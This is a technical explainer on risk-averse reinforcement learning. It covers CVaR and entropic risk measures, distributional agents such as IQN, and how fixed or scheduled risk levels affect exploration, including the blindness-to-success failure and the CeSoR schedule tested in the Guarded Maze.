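# Changing an agent's risk aversion over time, and what that does to exploration

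## What risk aversion is and how one number sets it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward as the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state. Standard training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent collects on average. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and in many methods a single number sets how much.

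An engineer can raise or lower that number while the agent trains or after deployment. The change affects what the agent learns as well as how carefully it behaves, because an agent learns from the actions it takes. A cautious agent may take fewer unfamiliar actions, so its current setting can limit which policies it finds later. This problem is harder in environments that keep producing new situations and where some mistakes are permanent.

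### The return and its distribution

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many tasks discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value, and a reward two steps away for 81%. The environment and sometimes the policy involve chance, so the same action in the same state can lead to different returns. The action's return distribution consists of those possible returns and their probabilities.

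The usual algorithms estimate only the average of this distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argued that the whole distribution is fundamental to learning, whereas earlier work had used it for narrower purposes such as risk-aware behaviour. The whole distribution is useful for handling risk because two actions can have the same average return but very different spreads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this difference matters in areas such as robotics, finance and drone control.

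In a simple example, an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always returns 5. The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A risk-neutral agent ranks actions by their average return, so it takes the risky one.

### Chance and ignorance

The one-in-ten chance of a loss is part of the environment, so the risky action can still go wrong however often the agent has tried it. Researchers call this kind of randomness, which more data does not remove, aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the agent doesn't know, and more data reduces it. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives autonomous driving as a case where epistemic uncertainty dominates, because the system is almost deterministic and the main uncertainty comes from missing information about the surroundings.

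The environment's randomness and the agent's uncertainty about it are easy to confuse, because the agent estimates that randomness from limited experience. Suppose the agent has tried the risky action three times. There is a 0.73 probability that all three tries paid 10. If they did, an estimate based only on those tries would be that the action always pays 10, and even an extremely risk-averse agent would choose it. Caution about chance doesn't protect the agent here, because its estimate includes no bad outcome. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They call the two kinds of uncertainty "intrinsic" and "parametric", and say that distributional methods are meant to capture the intrinsic kind.

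Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain to learn from them. An agent that has never tried the risky action must explore to find out that its average payoff is 8. One way to make an agent explore is to make it optimistic, so that it values an uncertain action near the top of its plausible range and therefore tries it. A pessimistic agent values the action near the bottom of that range. Optimism and pessimism are attitudes to ignorance, and an agent can in principle combine either with any attitude to chance.

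### Conditional value at risk

The most common way to express caution as a number is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which reinforcement learning borrowed from finance. CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of returns, where α is the risk level. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average of all returns, and as α falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) interprets a policy's CVaR in the same way, as the average return over the worst fraction α of its runs.

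In 100 typical runs of the risky action, 10 end at −10 and 90 end at 10. For α = 0.5, the action's value is the average of the worst 50 runs. These are 10 losses and 40 wins, so the value is 6. For α = 0.25, only the worst 25 runs count. These are 10 losses and 15 wins, so the value is 2. The safe action is worth 5 at every α, so the agent switches from the risky action to the safe one somewhere between α = 0.5 and α = 0.25.

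| Risk level α | Share of losses in the worst fraction | CVaR of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8 | risky |
| 0.5 | 20% | 6 | risky |
| 0.4 | 25% | 5 | tie |
| 0.25 | 40% | 2 | safe |
| 0.1 | 100% | −10 | safe |

Above α = 0.1, the risky action's CVaR is 10 − 2/α, which equals 5 at α = 0.4. At or below 0.1 it stays at −10, because the worst fraction of outcomes consists entirely of losses, so the size of the win has no effect. If the risky action paid 1,000 instead of 10 when it succeeded, its CVaR at α = 0.1 would still be −10.

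Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, use an equivalent formula that suits computation better:

CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − (1/α) · E[max(y − R, 0)] }

Here R is the return, E is the average, and y is a trial threshold. The formula takes the threshold and subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by α. For the risky action at α = 0.5, the best threshold is y = 10. The shortfall is 20 in one case out of ten, or 2 on average. Dividing by 0.5 gives 4, and 10 − 4 = 6, as before.

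Papers label CVaR levels differently, which can mislead readers. Work on costs usually uses the upper tail and labels it by the fraction of outcomes left out. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) gives an example of a cost distribution with a mean of 2.72 and a "95%" CVaR of 9. The 9 is the average of the worst 5% of costs, so it corresponds to α = 0.05 in the definition above.

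### The entropic measure

An older approach passes each return through an exponential curve before averaging. The entropic risk measure is

−(1/k) · log E[exp(−k·R)]

with k as the number that sets the caution. A low return R makes exp(−k·R) large, so losses dominate the average when k is large; the logarithm and the factor −1/k then convert the result back into units of reward. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, trace the underlying criterion, exponential utility, to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972.

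For the risky action, the measure gives 7.81 at k = 0.01, 6.83 at k = 0.05 and 5.06 at k = 0.10. It drops below 5 at k of about 0.101, and the agent switches to the safe action. The value is 0.75 at k = 0.2 and −7.70 at k = 1. When k is small, the measure is close to the average return minus k/2 times the variance, so a small positive k penalizes variance. Negative k makes the agent risk-seeking, giving extra weight to good outcomes. At k = −0.1, the risky action is worth 9.10, more than its average return. CVaR with α between 0 and 1 has no risk-seeking setting.

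Changing the units of reward also affects the two measures differently. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the CVaR agent still switches at α = 0.4, but the entropic agent now switches at k of about 0.01. CVaR scales in proportion to the returns, which Luo and Delage list as one of the four properties that define a "coherent" risk measure. The entropic measure lacks this property, so how cautious a given k makes the agent depends on the size of the rewards. If rewards grow during training, an agent with a constant k becomes more cautious.

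### Distortion functions

CVaR is one of a family of risk measures, each defined by a distortion function β. When the possible returns are ordered from worst to best, the return a fraction τ of the way along is called the τ-quantile. For the risky action, the quantiles are −10 up to τ = 0.1 and 10 after that. The ordinary average is the average of the quantiles at values of τ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A distortion function replaces each drawn τ with β(τ) before the quantile is taken, so some parts of the range get more weight than others. CVaR uses β(τ) = α·τ, which places every draw in the worst fraction α of returns.

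In the example, a distortion affects the choice only through p, the share of draws that land in the first tenth of the line. The risky action is worth 10 − 20p, so the choice flips at p = 0.25, where the loss counts two and a half times as heavily as its true probability warrants. One alternative that Dabney and colleagues tested is a function due to Wang, which converts τ to a position on the normal bell curve, shifts it by η and converts it back. A negative shift is risk-averse, a positive one is risk-seeking, and the choice in the example flips at η of about −0.61. Unlike CVaR, this function leaves some weight on every return, although the weight on the best ones can become vanishingly small.

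The difference between the entropic measure and the distortion family comes from decision theory. Expected utility, the textbook theory of rational choice, transforms the value of each outcome and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The entropic measure does this with an exponential curve. Distortion measures transform the probabilities instead. Dabney and colleagues credit the axioms for this second approach to Yaari, who in 1987 replaced expected utility's independence axiom, which people regularly violate in experiments.

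### How a network learns the distribution

All of this requires an estimate of the return distribution, which the agent can get from the implicit quantile network (IQN) of Dabney and colleagues. IQN extends the deep Q-network, a standard agent whose neural network outputs one average return per action. IQN's network takes the position τ as an extra input and outputs the return at that position for each action. It accepts any position, whereas earlier distributional agents had to fix a list of possible returns or a list of positions in advance.

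Training uses single steps of experience, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For each step, the algorithm draws a position τ for the estimate and an independent position τ′ for the target. The target is the reward plus the discounted return that the network predicts at τ′ for the next state, assuming the agent takes its preferred action there. The algorithm then compares the network's estimate at τ with this target and penalizes each unit of error by τ if the estimate is below the target and by 1 − τ if it is above.

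The lopsidedness is what pulls each output to the right quantile. Take the risky action at τ = 0.05, start with an estimate of −10 and raise it by one unit. In the 10% of cases that pay −10 the penalty goes up by 0.95, which adds 0.095 on average. In the 90% that pay 10 it goes down by 0.05, which saves 0.045. Raising the estimate does not pay, and it stays at −10. At τ = 0.25 the same calculation gives an increase of 0.075 against a saving of 0.225, so the estimate climbs until it reaches 10. (The published penalty also smooths small errors, which changes little.)

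To act with risk level α, the agent draws positions between 0 and α, averages the network's outputs for each action and takes the action with the highest average. Dabney and colleagues used 32 draws. Changing α changes the range of the draws but leaves the network's weights as they are. In the example, if the network is accurate, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 immediately switches the agent from the risky action to the safe one.

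IQN also did well for its time as an ordinary risk-neutral agent. Its median score over 57 Atari video games was 218% of the human baseline, compared with 193% for the closest earlier quantile method. The basic design doesn't stop the network from putting the 5% quantile above the 10% quantile, which is a weakness for risk control. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) reviews later variants that force the outputs to rise with τ.

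### Three places where the number can act

The phrase "at α = 0.25" in a paper's results may mean several things, because a learning agent uses its estimates at more than one point.

The number can be part of the training objective, where it defines the target policy, the policy that the agent is trying to learn. It can be part of the behaviour policy, which acts during training and collects the data. Or it can be applied only after training, when the agent uses its learned distribution to pick an action. If the objective in the example uses α = 0.25 and the behaviour policy chooses between the two actions at random, the agent sees many wins and losses, learns that the risky action is worth 2 at this level, and settles on the safe one. If only the behaviour policy uses α = 0.25, the agent stops taking the risky action once its estimate for that action falls below 5, so a risk-neutral target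 policy has to be learned from the few tries made before then. If α is applied only after training, the agent learns exactly as a risk-neutral agent would and is cautious only when it picks actions afterwards.

Naskar and colleagues tested the first arrangement on a grid of 4 by 12 squares, with a cliff along the bottom edge between start and goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall a penalty of 30. The agent slips with probability 0.02 in the row next to the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and never in the top row, which makes the shortest route the riskiest. A fixed random behaviour policy collected the data for every method, over 500 episodes and ten repetitions. All the caution therefore came from the exponential-utility objective, and its risk parameter could not have kept the agent from exploring any part of the grid. With a risk parameter of 0.0001, one of their two algorithms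 learned much the same route as a risk-neutral agent, close to the cliff. With a parameter of 10, both learned safer routes farther away.

The Atari experiments of Dabney and colleagues are hard to interpret because the distortion affects both the training target and the actions that collect the data. On six games, scored by ordinary average return, two risk-averse settings clearly beat the neutral agent on *Asterix* and *Assault*, but the more cautious of them, CVaR at α = 0.1, did somewhat worse on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. A risk-seeking setting did significantly worse than neutral on three of the six, although Dabney and colleagues had expected it to strengthen exploration. They suggest that risk aversion may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, but leave the question open. The experiments don't show whether the cautious agents gained from a better objective or from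 better data.

A subtler version of the same issue arises inside the objective when the policy is random, as it usually is during exploration. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions and uses α = 0.25. If the coin toss counts as part of the risk, the worst quarter of all runs contains every loss from the risky action plus some safe payoffs, and the policy is worth 2. If the agent values each action separately and then averages the two values, the policy is worth 3.5. Luo and Delage choose the second definition, partly because the first treats exploration as a source of risk and so may discourage it.

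### A changing risk level and a dynamic risk measure

An agent's risk level can change during training or deployment, and it is called a risk schedule when a rule fixes its values before training starts. For instance, Wu and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while α rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 and then fell back to 0.1. A dynamic risk measure is easily confused with a changing risk level, but it is a way of evaluating a sequence of rewards, and its α may never change.

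The contrast is with a static measure, which looks once at the total return of the episode. A dynamic measure starts at the last step, replaces the uncertain reward there with its risk-adjusted value, adds that value to the reward one step earlier, applies the risk measure again, and works back to the start:

ρ(R₁ + ρ(R₂ + ρ(R₃ + …)))

where ρ is the risk measure and R₁, R₂, R₃ are the rewards in order. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) describes the static version as capturing risk over the whole run and the recursive one as handling it locally at each step.

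If the agent takes the risky action twice in a row, the total is 20 with probability 0.81, 0 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. At α = 0.1, static CVaR averages the worst ten cases in a hundred, which are one with two losses and nine that net to zero, and gives −2. Dynamic CVaR, calculated recursively, gives −10 for the second play and another −10 for the first, for a total of −20. It treats the worst tenth as if it happened at both steps, which occurs in only one run in a hundred. An agent using the static measure would therefore refuse a certain −5 in place of the two plays, while one using the dynamic measure would accept it. The two measures can also agree, as they do at α = 0.5, where both value the pair of plays at 12.

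Researchers accept this extra pessimism because the recursion is convenient. Luo and Delage explain that it lets the best policy depend on the current state alone, whereas the best policy under a static measure generally depends on what has already happened in the episode. The recursive form also guarantees time consistency, meaning that if an agent will rank one plan above another tomorrow, it does not reverse that ranking today. A static measure can violate this even when α stays fixed. Under standard conditions, a time-consistent measure must also have the recursive form, according to a proof that Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) cite in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*. "Dynamic" is strictly the broader term and "nested" the name for the recursive kind, but Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, note that reinforcement-learning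 papers use the two interchangeably. Their own framework assigns a risk attitude to each time step and lets it change.

An agent's effective risk aversion can also change during an episode when its setting is constant. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a result by Godin that optimising static CVaR at a fixed level is equivalent, under technical conditions, to using a conditional CVaR whose level varies during the episode, though the sequence of levels is difficult to work out. Discounting has a similar effect on exponential utility. In the direct formulation that Naskar and colleagues review, each step multiplies the effective risk parameter by the discount factor, so with a factor of 0.9 the parameter falls to about 35% of its initial value after ten steps. A recursion that Porteus proposed in 1975 holds the parameter constant,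 and the two formulations can rank policies differently.

IQN fits neither the static nor the dynamic definition. At every state it applies α to the return still to come, ignoring what the agent has already won or lost, but the distribution it passes back from step to step has no risk adjustment. This makes no difference in the one-step example, but it does over longer tasks. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis by Lim and Malik showing that methods of this type learn a policy that is optimal for neither objective. An IQN agent running at α = 0.25 therefore may not have the best attainable average over its worst quarter of episodes, so anyone comparing risk levels has to measure that average directly.

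## How risk aversion stops an agent from exploring

Risk aversion can keep an agent from finding a good policy in two ways. The agent may avoid an action, so it never collects the experience that would show the action is good. Or it may collect that experience but leave it out of training. More exploration only helps with the first problem, so a designer needs to know which one the agent has.

### Avoidance that confirms itself

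A bandit is a task with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between actions, called arms, and sees only the reward from the arm it chose. Suppose the agent knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, but the agent doesn't know the probability. The unknown arm gives 0.7 on average, so each time the agent chooses the safe arm, it gets 0.2 less on average than it could have.

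The agent starts from a uniform prior, which means that it considers every win probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After w wins and l losses, its average estimate of that probability is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). It scores the unknown arm by

score = mean − c × standard deviation

and tries the arm whenever the score is at least 0.5. The standard deviation measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the win probability, so a positive c makes the agent pessimistic and a negative c makes it optimistic.

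Before the first try, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29. With c = 1 the score is 0.21, so the agent takes the safe arm. It receives 0.5 but learns nothing about the other arm, so the score stays at 0.21 and the agent never tries the unknown arm. Yet the same agent would prefer that arm if it had enough data. After 70 wins in 100 tries, the score at c = 1 would be 0.65.

With c = 0 the score starts at exactly 0.5 and the agent tries the arm. A loss on the first try, which has probability 0.3, lowers the score to 0.33 and ends the trials. An agent that wins first continues after one later loss, but it stops as soon as its losses outnumber its wins. The probability that losses ever outnumber wins is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. With c = −1 the agent continues after one early loss but stops if the first two tries are both losses, which has probability 0.09. Later runs of losses raise the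 total probability of stopping to about 11.5%.

| c | Score before any try | After one loss | After two losses | Chance of settling on the safe arm for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | never tried | never tried | 100% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | never reached | 43% |
| −1 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 11.5% |

Aversion to chance can have the same effect without any penalty for ignorance. Take an agent that values each arm by its CVaR at α = 0.8. If it knew the true odds, it would count 30 losses and 50 wins in the worst 80 of 100 tries, value the arm at 0.625 and take it. Starting from an estimated win probability of 0.5, it instead counts 50 losses and 30 wins, values the arm at 0.375 and never tries it, even though the arm meets its own standard of caution. Below α = 0.6, the agent would prefer the safe arm even with full knowledge, so by its own measure it would lose nothing by avoiding the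 other arm.

Lowering c later can get an agent to try the arm, but setting it to neutral (c = 0) may not be enough. An agent that ran at c = 1 and switches to c = 0 will try the arm for the first time. An agent that ran at c = 0 and stopped after a single loss is already neutral, so the arm's score stays at 0.33. That agent resumes only if c falls to about −0.71 or lower.

### The hot stove effect

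Organisational researchers described this pattern before it became a concern in machine learning. Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and argued that people and organisations can look risk-averse and resistant to change simply because they learn by repeating what worked. A learner drops an option that at first looks worse than it is, so the error is never corrected, but keeps choosing an option that looks better than it is and so discovers the mistake. This biases the learner against risky and novel options.

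Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but makes the learner persist longer with options that really are poor. The bandit shows both effects. If the agent with c = 0 has to try the unknown arm ten times before it can drop it, its chance of settling on the safe arm for good falls from 43% to about 11%. But if the unknown arm's true win probability were 0.3, the agent would score 2 points less on average over those ten tries than it would with the safe arm.

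*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias can appear even when the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. In its example, a learner takes two samples of a payoff with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two samples average above 0, it takes ten more; otherwise it takes only one more. The average of all its samples has an expected value of −0.141, and about 59% of such learners finish below 0. This happens because ten new samples dilute a first average of 1 to about 1/6, while one new sample dilutes a first average of −1 only to about −2/3. The bias grows with the spread of the payoffs. At a standard deviation of 5 it is −0.705, so the learner underestimates a highly variable option more than a steady one with the same average. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, but an agent that has stopped trying an option gets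 no more samples of it.

Correct statistical reasoning removes only part of the problem. Bayesian learners, who weigh each sample properly against their prior, hold beliefs that are right on average across all the cases the prior allows. But Denrell shows that, when the prior and the payoffs are both normally distributed, more than half of these learners end up with a belief below the prior mean if they sample more after good early results. The bandit agent with c = 0 also updates its beliefs correctly, but it gets stuck because of how it chooses what to sample next.

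An agent may behave cautiously even if nobody set it to be cautious. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies ε-greedy, a common learning rule that usually takes the action with the best estimate and occasionally takes a random one. When two actions have the same average payoff, the probability that the agent chooses the less variable one approaches 1 under a wide range of conditions. The agent can also favour the less variable action for a while when the other pays more on average. Haupt and Narayanan restored risk-neutral behaviour by using optimistic estimates for actions with little data, which work much like a negative c in the bandit. Reweighting the data by how likely the agent was to choose each action also worked.

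### Training only on the worst episodes

An agent can also try a good action many times and still fail to learn from it. This happens in policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy's parameters to improve the objective. The agent runs a batch of N episodes, choosing actions at random according to the policy's current probabilities, and the algorithm then changes those probabilities based on the returns.

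Tamar, Glassner and Mannor developed the standard version for CVaR in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014). It uses only the worst fraction α of the batch:

gradient ≈ 1/(αN) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the batch's α-quantile, the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction α of episodes. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability for the action taken at step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the parameter change that would make that action more likely.

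Episodes above q have no influence on the update, and the weight Rᵢ − q is negative or zero for every episode in the sum. The update therefore makes the actions from the worst episodes less likely, and other actions become more likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

A small batch shows how learning can stop. Suppose the agent runs 20 episodes with α = 0.25, so it trains on the worst five. In two episodes it runs into a hazard and gets returns of −60 and −40. In eight it wanders until time runs out and gets −32. In the other ten it takes a safe route to the goal and gets 2. The worst five returns are −60, −40, −32, −32 and −32, so q is −32 and the weights are −28, −8, 0, 0 and 0. The update correctly discourages the actions that led to the hazard.

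Suppose the next batch has no hazard episodes, and the agent wanders in ten episodes and succeeds in ten. The worst five returns are all −32, so every weight is zero and so is the gradient. The policy stops changing even though half of the episodes succeeded. Small improvements don't help, because the CVaR of the batch stays at −32 until fewer than five of the 20 episodes fail. At α = 1, q would be 2, each failed episode would have a weight of −34, and the agent would keep learning. A schedule that starts at α = 1 and lowers it gradually can therefore help.

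Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) named this failure "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. It is separate from the ordinary waste of data in CVaR training. A learner at α = 0.05 discards 95% of its episodes. It can still learn to avoid the worst of the remaining 5% if their returns differ, but it stops learning if those returns are all equal.

### Tail barriers

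Greenberg and colleagues say a policy has a β-tail barrier if at least the worst fraction β of its returns are identical. If β is larger than α, a small change in the policy leaves its CVaR unchanged, so the true gradient is zero. Tail barriers can easily form when rewards take only a few distinct values. Earlier analyses of the CVaR policy gradient often missed them because they assumed continuous rewards.

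A learner trains on a sample of episodes, so a lucky batch might contain few enough failures to let it past the barrier. Greenberg and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits how likely this is. For a policy with a β-tail barrier where β > α, the probability that the learner avoids blindness to success during the next n training steps is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and a million training steps, the exponent is −32 and the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The paper gives it as less than 10⁻⁷.

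The proof starts from the fact that, on average, 100 of the 400 episodes fall inside the barrier. The batch quantile q can rise above the barrier only if about 20 or fewer do. This is extremely unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample proportion is likely to stray from its true value. If q doesn't rise above the barrier, the gradient is zero, so the policy doesn't change and the probability is the same for the next batch. Multiplying the probability for one step by n gives the bound.

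A larger batch makes escape less likely, because N appears in the exponent. The theorem is much weaker when the barrier is only slightly wider than α. With β = 0.10 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound for a single step is 0.14, and over a million steps it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. Escape in the theorem also means only that q rises above the barrier at least once, so the learner could escape and still fail to learn the successful behaviour.

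### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a maze in which the safest policy is easy to recognise. The agent starts in the lower left of an 8-by-8 grid and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. If the guard is there, the agent loses a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent can't tell in advance whether the guard is there.

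The guard takes 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per crossing on average, fewer than an agent loses on the extra steps of the long route, so a risk-neutral agent should take the short route. An agent with α = 0.05 gives the most weight to the worst twentieth of crossings, in which the guard takes about 76 points on average, so it should take the long route.

The standard CVaR learner trained for 250 steps with a batch of 400 episodes per step, and each update used only the worst 5%, or 20 episodes. At first, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and about 10% by the long one. The learner soon began to avoid the guard, and the long route's share rose to as much as 50% around the fifteenth batch. None of the long-route episodes were in the worst 5%, so the learner never trained on them.

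After about ten batches, the agent usually reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst 20 episodes. Those episodes all returned −32, so the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues attribute most of the later changes in the policy to momentum in the optimiser, which carries part of earlier updates forward. Those updates had pushed the agent to avoid the guard, so the momentum didn't help it reach the target. By the thirtieth batch, about 90% of episodes returned −32.

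It isn't clear that more exploration would have helped, because at its best the agent already found the long route in about 200 of 400 episodes. Greenberg and colleagues report that two common fixes also fail. Larger batches don't bring the long route into the worst 5%, and starting from a policy trained to be risk-neutral only steers the learner to the short route.

The maze contributes to the problem. An episode can last 160 steps, but the step penalty stops at 32 points, so an agent that almost reaches the target gets the same return as one that never leaves the starting area. A penalty based on distance from the target would give failed episodes different returns and might remove the barrier. But many ordinary tasks also combine a fixed penalty per step with a time limit, so every episode that runs out of time can get the same return.

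Greenberg and colleagues trace the variation in returns to the conditions of the environment, which they call "epistemic", and the agent's own actions, which they call "aleatoric". These labels differ from standard usage, in which the guard's presence is aleatoric and the agent's ignorance of the long route's value is epistemic. Their distinction is still useful because CVaR training treats a low return the same way whether it comes from bad luck in the environment or a poor choice by the agent. In the maze, the agent's own failures to reach the target filled the worst 5% of returns, so the agent got no practice in dealing with the guard.

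### Other algorithms and tasks

Greenberg and colleagues also ran the maze experiment with quantile regression DQN, a distributional predecessor of IQN. The table compares its test results with those of the policy gradient learners. The repaired learner in the last row combines a schedule for α with extra training on harsh conditions.

| Learner | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
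| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Risk-neutral distributional agent | 3 | −73 |
| Distributional agent, α applied only after training | −32 | −39 |
| Distributional agent, α applied during and after training | −32 | −32 |
| Repaired CVaR policy gradient | 2 | −7 |

The standard CVaR learner did improve on the risk-neutral one by its own measure, since a guaranteed −32 is better than an average of −63 over the worst 5% of episodes. But it stopped at −32 even though a far better cautious policy was available.

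The distributional agent also scored −32 when it used α throughout. Greenberg and colleagues argue that it can suffer the same blindness because its policy still depends on the lowest returns. The score fits that explanation, but their theorem covers only the policy gradient.

Applying α only after training avoids CVaR's effect on learning, yet it gave an even lower CVaR of −39. The network had learned to predict the returns from each action assuming the agent then followed its risk-neutral policy. Once the agent chooses cautiously at every step, those predictions no longer match what happens. Training a risk-neutral agent and lowering α at the end therefore doesn't reliably produce a good cautious agent.

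*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure in a modified 6-by-6 maze, where one square on the short route gives a highly variable reward. At α = 0.1 and 50 episodes per update, the standard CVaR learner failed to find a reasonable policy. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a vanishing gradient and show that the return distribution has a flat lower end early in training.

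Luo and colleagues overcame the flat tail by building a risk-neutral policy into the learner. This may have worked, even though starting from a risk-neutral policy failed in the Guarded Maze, because the agent mixes this policy, which stays fixed, with an adjustable one and learns how much of each to use in every state. In their maze, the cautious route differs from the neutral one mainly in the first move, so the agent has little to change. Luo and colleagues expect the approach to suit tasks where caution matters only in some states.

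Their results with simulated robots are more mixed. At α = 0.2, the standard CVaR learner balanced a pendulum while staying out of a region with noisy rewards. Each balanced step earns a point, so failed episodes of different lengths have different returns, which may be why no barrier stopped it. The same learner failed with two walking robots, staying close to its starting point. With 15 episodes per update, it trained on only the worst three, and the formula gives the best of those three a weight of zero. Too little data could therefore explain that failure as well as a flat tail could.

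In Greenberg and colleagues' driving simulation, the standard learner at α = 0.01 ended with a worse CVaR than a risk-neutral learner. In their task of assigning servers to user requests, it found a workable but expensive policy that kept eight servers running at all times, while the risk-neutral learner normally used four.

Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, list blindness to success and vanishing gradients as limitations of the CVaR policy gradient. Most of the fixes they review let every episode in the batch contribute to the update. Their own method adds a second term to the objective, which estimates the quantiles of the lower tail from all the data, so successful episodes also influence the policy.

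## Risk schedules fixed before training

A learner that trains only on its worst episodes may never use its good ones. Greenberg and colleagues address this by starting with a risk-neutral learner, which uses every episode, and making it more cautious as training goes on. Their algorithm, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), sets the risk level at training step m to

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(ρM))

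where α is the final risk level, M is the total number of training steps, and ρ is the share of training over which the level falls. In the Guarded Maze, α = 0.05, M = 250 and ρ = 0.8. The level therefore falls in a straight line for 200 steps, passing 0.525 at step 100, and stays at 0.05 for the last 50. With 400 episodes per step, this schedule on its own gives the learner the worst 210 episodes at step 100 and the worst 20 from step 200 onwards.

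A tail barrier stops learning only if it is wider than the current risk level α′, so no barrier can stop learning at α′ = 1. As α′ falls by about half a percentage point per step, narrower barriers can stop learning too. If half of the agent's episodes still ended in the same worst return at step 106, the gradient would be zero, just as it is for the standard learner. The agent therefore has to learn to avoid its most common failure faster than α′ falls. Greenberg and colleagues describe the linear schedule as a heuristic and leave the design of a better one to future work.

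### Adding harsh conditions

In the maze, a neutral start first steers the learner towards the short route past the guard. CeSoR counters this with a sampler, separate from the agent, that makes harsh conditions more frequent during training. The sampler controls the probability that the guard is there and the guard's average charge. No one has to specify which conditions are harsh, because after each batch the sampler takes roughly the worst 20% of episodes and resets both values to their weighted averages in those episodes. If most of the bad episodes had a guard, the guard will appear more often in the next batch.

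One-fifth of each batch, or 80 episodes, still comes from the original maze and determines the threshold below which a return counts as bad. The other 320 episodes come from the harsher maze, so more than 5% of the batch can fall below the threshold even at α′ = 0.05, which gives the learner more data to train on.

To correct for the extra guards, the algorithm weights each episode by how likely its conditions are in the original maze compared with the altered one. Suppose the sampler raises the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the charge unchanged. An episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and one without gets 0.8/0.4 = 2. With exact weights and the same threshold, the updates would have the same average as without the sampler, but less noise. Greenberg and colleagues nevertheless credit the sampler with keeping the learner risk-averse during the neutral phase.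 Part of the explanation may be that they limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which leaves the harshest episodes over-represented.

They tested each component separately in the maze:

| Learner | Schedule | Sampler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | no | no | reaches neither the guard nor the target |
| CeR | no | yes | still blind to success |
| SoR | yes | no | takes the short, risky route |
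| CeSoR | yes | yes | takes the long, safe route |

The schedule-only learner trained on successful long-route episodes, but it settled on the short route while it was still close to risk-neutral. The short route returns about 4 on average (10.4 minus the guard's average charge of 6.4), and the long route returns about 2. At risk levels above 0.2, the charge counts as 6.4/α′. By a rough calculation that ignores other variation in the returns, the long route becomes the better choice when α′ falls below about 0.76, so the learner's preference should have changed around step 50. But according to Greenberg and colleagues, by the time this learner is cautious enough to avoid the short route, it no longer samples the long one, so it can't learn it.

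In the driving simulation, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The leading car picks a new action every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. With a final α of 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept a longer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare crashes of the risk-neutral agent. Greenberg and colleagues repeated the component test here, and the schedule and the sampler each did worse alone than together, on both average return and CVaR. In the server task, CeSoR kept five servers running and added more when demand peaked, while the standard learner kept eight.

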